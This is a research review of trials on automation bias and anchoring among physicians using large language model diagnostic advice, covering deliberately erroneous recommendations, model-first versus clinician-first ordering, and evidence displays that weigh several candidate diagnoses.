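*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included training in evaluating AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half received its unmodified recommendations, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three cases. About 70% of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

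| | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the errors affected only the other three, the loss on those was about 28 points in the reasoning score and 37 points in first-choice diagnoses.

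Wrong advice still affected physicians who had taken the course, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. Because it also had no group without AI, the difference in scores combines the harm done by wrong advice with the loss of the help that correct advice would have given. A physician who had no idea of the diagnosis and copied a wrong one lowered the score as much as one who abandoned a correct diagnosis.

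Experience seems to protect clinicians somewhat from anchoring on a wrong answer. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, so the drop in accuracy may be larger than it would be with an unfamiliar system.

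Most trials use whatever advice the model gives, which is usually good. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes an early trial of this kind with GPT-4, and *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the results. Fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases, using their usual resources with or without the model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. Automation bias can't explain the small difference between the two groups, because physicians who copied the model's answers would have scored much higher.

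### Who goes first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same six cases to test whether the order of the two opinions matters. They gave GPT-4 instructions for working with a clinician and randomly assigned 70 US physicians to one of two groups:

- In the model-first group, 27 physicians entered the case and could read the model's five diagnoses and suggested next steps before writing their own answers.
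- In the clinician-first group, 43 physicians wrote their answers using ordinary resources. They then pasted the case and their answers into the model, read its response, and kept or revised what they had written.

The average score was 85% when the model went first and 82% when the clinician did, compared with 75% for the clinician-first group's answers before they used the model. The three-point difference could be due to chance, as the trial was designed to detect a difference of ten points. On the part of the score that covers the final diagnosis and next steps, the model-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically reliable difference. In the clinician-first group, this part of the score rose in 52 cases after physicians used the model and fell in 12 (about 8%).

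Neither order kept both opinions independent. When the model went first, nobody recorded the physician's unaided opinion. When the clinician went first, the clinician's list influenced the model's, even though the model had been told to disregard it. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases for this influence. All three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's list in 48% of clinician-first cases, but in only 3% of model-first cases. Asking the model first but hiding its list until the physician has committed to an answer would keep both opinions independent, but the trial didn't test this.

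The higher scores in the model-first group don't rule out anchoring. The model alone averaged 87%, so anchoring on its answers would have improved most physicians' scores. Whether physicians see the model's answer first matters more for safety when the model is wrong, and this trial included no deliberate errors. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion if they saw it before forming their own judgment.

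In the study by McDuff and colleagues, the clinician always went first. Each of the 302 journal cases went to two physicians, who wrote a list of up to ten diagnoses without help and then revised it. One could use internet search and reference works, and the other could use these and the language model. Top-10 accuracy was 51.7% with the model, 44.4% with search and 36.1% without the model. (The paper also gives 33.6% for unassisted physicians when it compares them with the model alone.)

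Top-10 accuracy is a poor test of anchoring, because a physician can add the model's suggestions to a list without removing the diagnoses already on it. The physicians' use of other sources is better evidence. Physicians in the search group used the reference work UpToDate in 34% of tasks and Google in 30%. Those with the model could use the same sources but did so in fewer than 5% of tasks, so the model largely replaced the sources they might have used to check it.

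The table compares physicians without a model, physicians with a model, and the model alone. The last figure in the bottom row is calculated from the paper's counts.

| Study | Measure | Physicians without the model | Physicians with it | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Median reasoning score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, clinician first | Average reasoning score | 75% | 82% | 87% |
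| Everett and colleagues, model first | Average reasoning score | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| McDuff and colleagues | Top-10 accuracy | 36.1% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Correct answers | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

Physicians using a model scored lower than the model alone in every comparison, though the gaps in Everett and colleagues' trial could be due to chance. The physicians must have missed or rejected some good advice. A remedy that only makes physicians more suspicious of the model could lead them to miss more correct diagnoses than it helps them make.

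### One answer, or the case for and against several

If showing clinicians a single diagnosis anchors them on it, showing several, with the evidence for and against each, might weaken the effect. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes such a system, called "evaluative AI". The user chooses which hypotheses to examine, and the system provides evidence for and against each without necessarily recommending one. It can also present the evidence contrastively, as reasons to favor one hypothesis over another. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that applies this approach to images of possible skin cancers.

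Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with members of the public, who judged whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. For each feature of a house, such as its age, their program calculated

weight of evidence = log [ P(feature | this price range) / P(feature | the other price ranges) ]

This is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. A positive value supports the price range, and a negative value counts against it. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence, and a third saw the evidence for all three price ranges, but neither saw the answer.

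The third group made the best decisions. Its members followed wrong AI predictions less often than the first group did, but rejected correct ones slightly more often. The comparison with the second group is a better test of the display, because neither group saw a recommendation. The third group's advantage over the second suggests that seeing evidence about the alternatives helps in itself. But judging a house price from six features is much simpler than diagnosing a patient, and the participants had no professional expertise.

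No published trial appears to have compared the two displays with clinicians. *DiagLink* (2026) comes close. Its screen shows three candidate diagnoses, with longer bars for likelier ones and stronger colors for those that would be more dangerous to miss. A diagram places symptoms common to all three in the center, which makes the distinguishing symptoms easier to spot. Twelve physicians used one version that showed the candidates from the start and another that hid them until the physician had committed to a diagnosis. The paper reports no noticeable anchoring, but each version had only 12 consultations, so a substantial effect could have gone undetected. Both versions also showed three candidates, so the experiment did not test how many to show.

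The system in the Tool to Teammate trial also produced a table of the clinician's and the model's diagnoses, with the evidence for and against each. Everett and colleagues credit their design for the gain of 7 to 10 points, because ordinary access to GPT-4 had added only two points in the earlier trial. The table may have contributed, but both groups could see it, so the trial didn't test its effect. The physicians also had more experience with AI: only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. A facilitator showed them how to paste in the whole case, so the model had all the facts.

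Adding reasons to a single answer doesn't seem to be enough to prevent anchoring. Michigan Engineering describes an experiment in which 457 hospital clinicians had help from an AI that highlighted the parts of a chest X-ray behind its estimate of pneumonia. According to a summary by Bokov and colleagues, systematically biased advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy, and the highlighting did not eliminate the effect.

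Citations can make a wrong answer more convincing. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether each passage that CORA cited supported its answer. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they found no support, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one passage supported CORA. When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, 77% of those who found support corrected their mistake, compared with 34% of those who found none. The numbers are small, and physicians who were already leaning towards CORA's answer may have rated its sources more generously.

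Across the 219 disagreements, physicians saw support in 71% of cases when CORA was right and 48% when it was wrong, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5. Their willingness to follow CORA changed far more than such weak evidence justified. The passages came with CORA's answer alone, and many could be about the right disease or drug without showing that the answer was correct. Showing several candidates would let a physician check whether the same passage fits another one equally well, but it would also give the model more opportunities to write a persuasive case for a wrong diagnosis.
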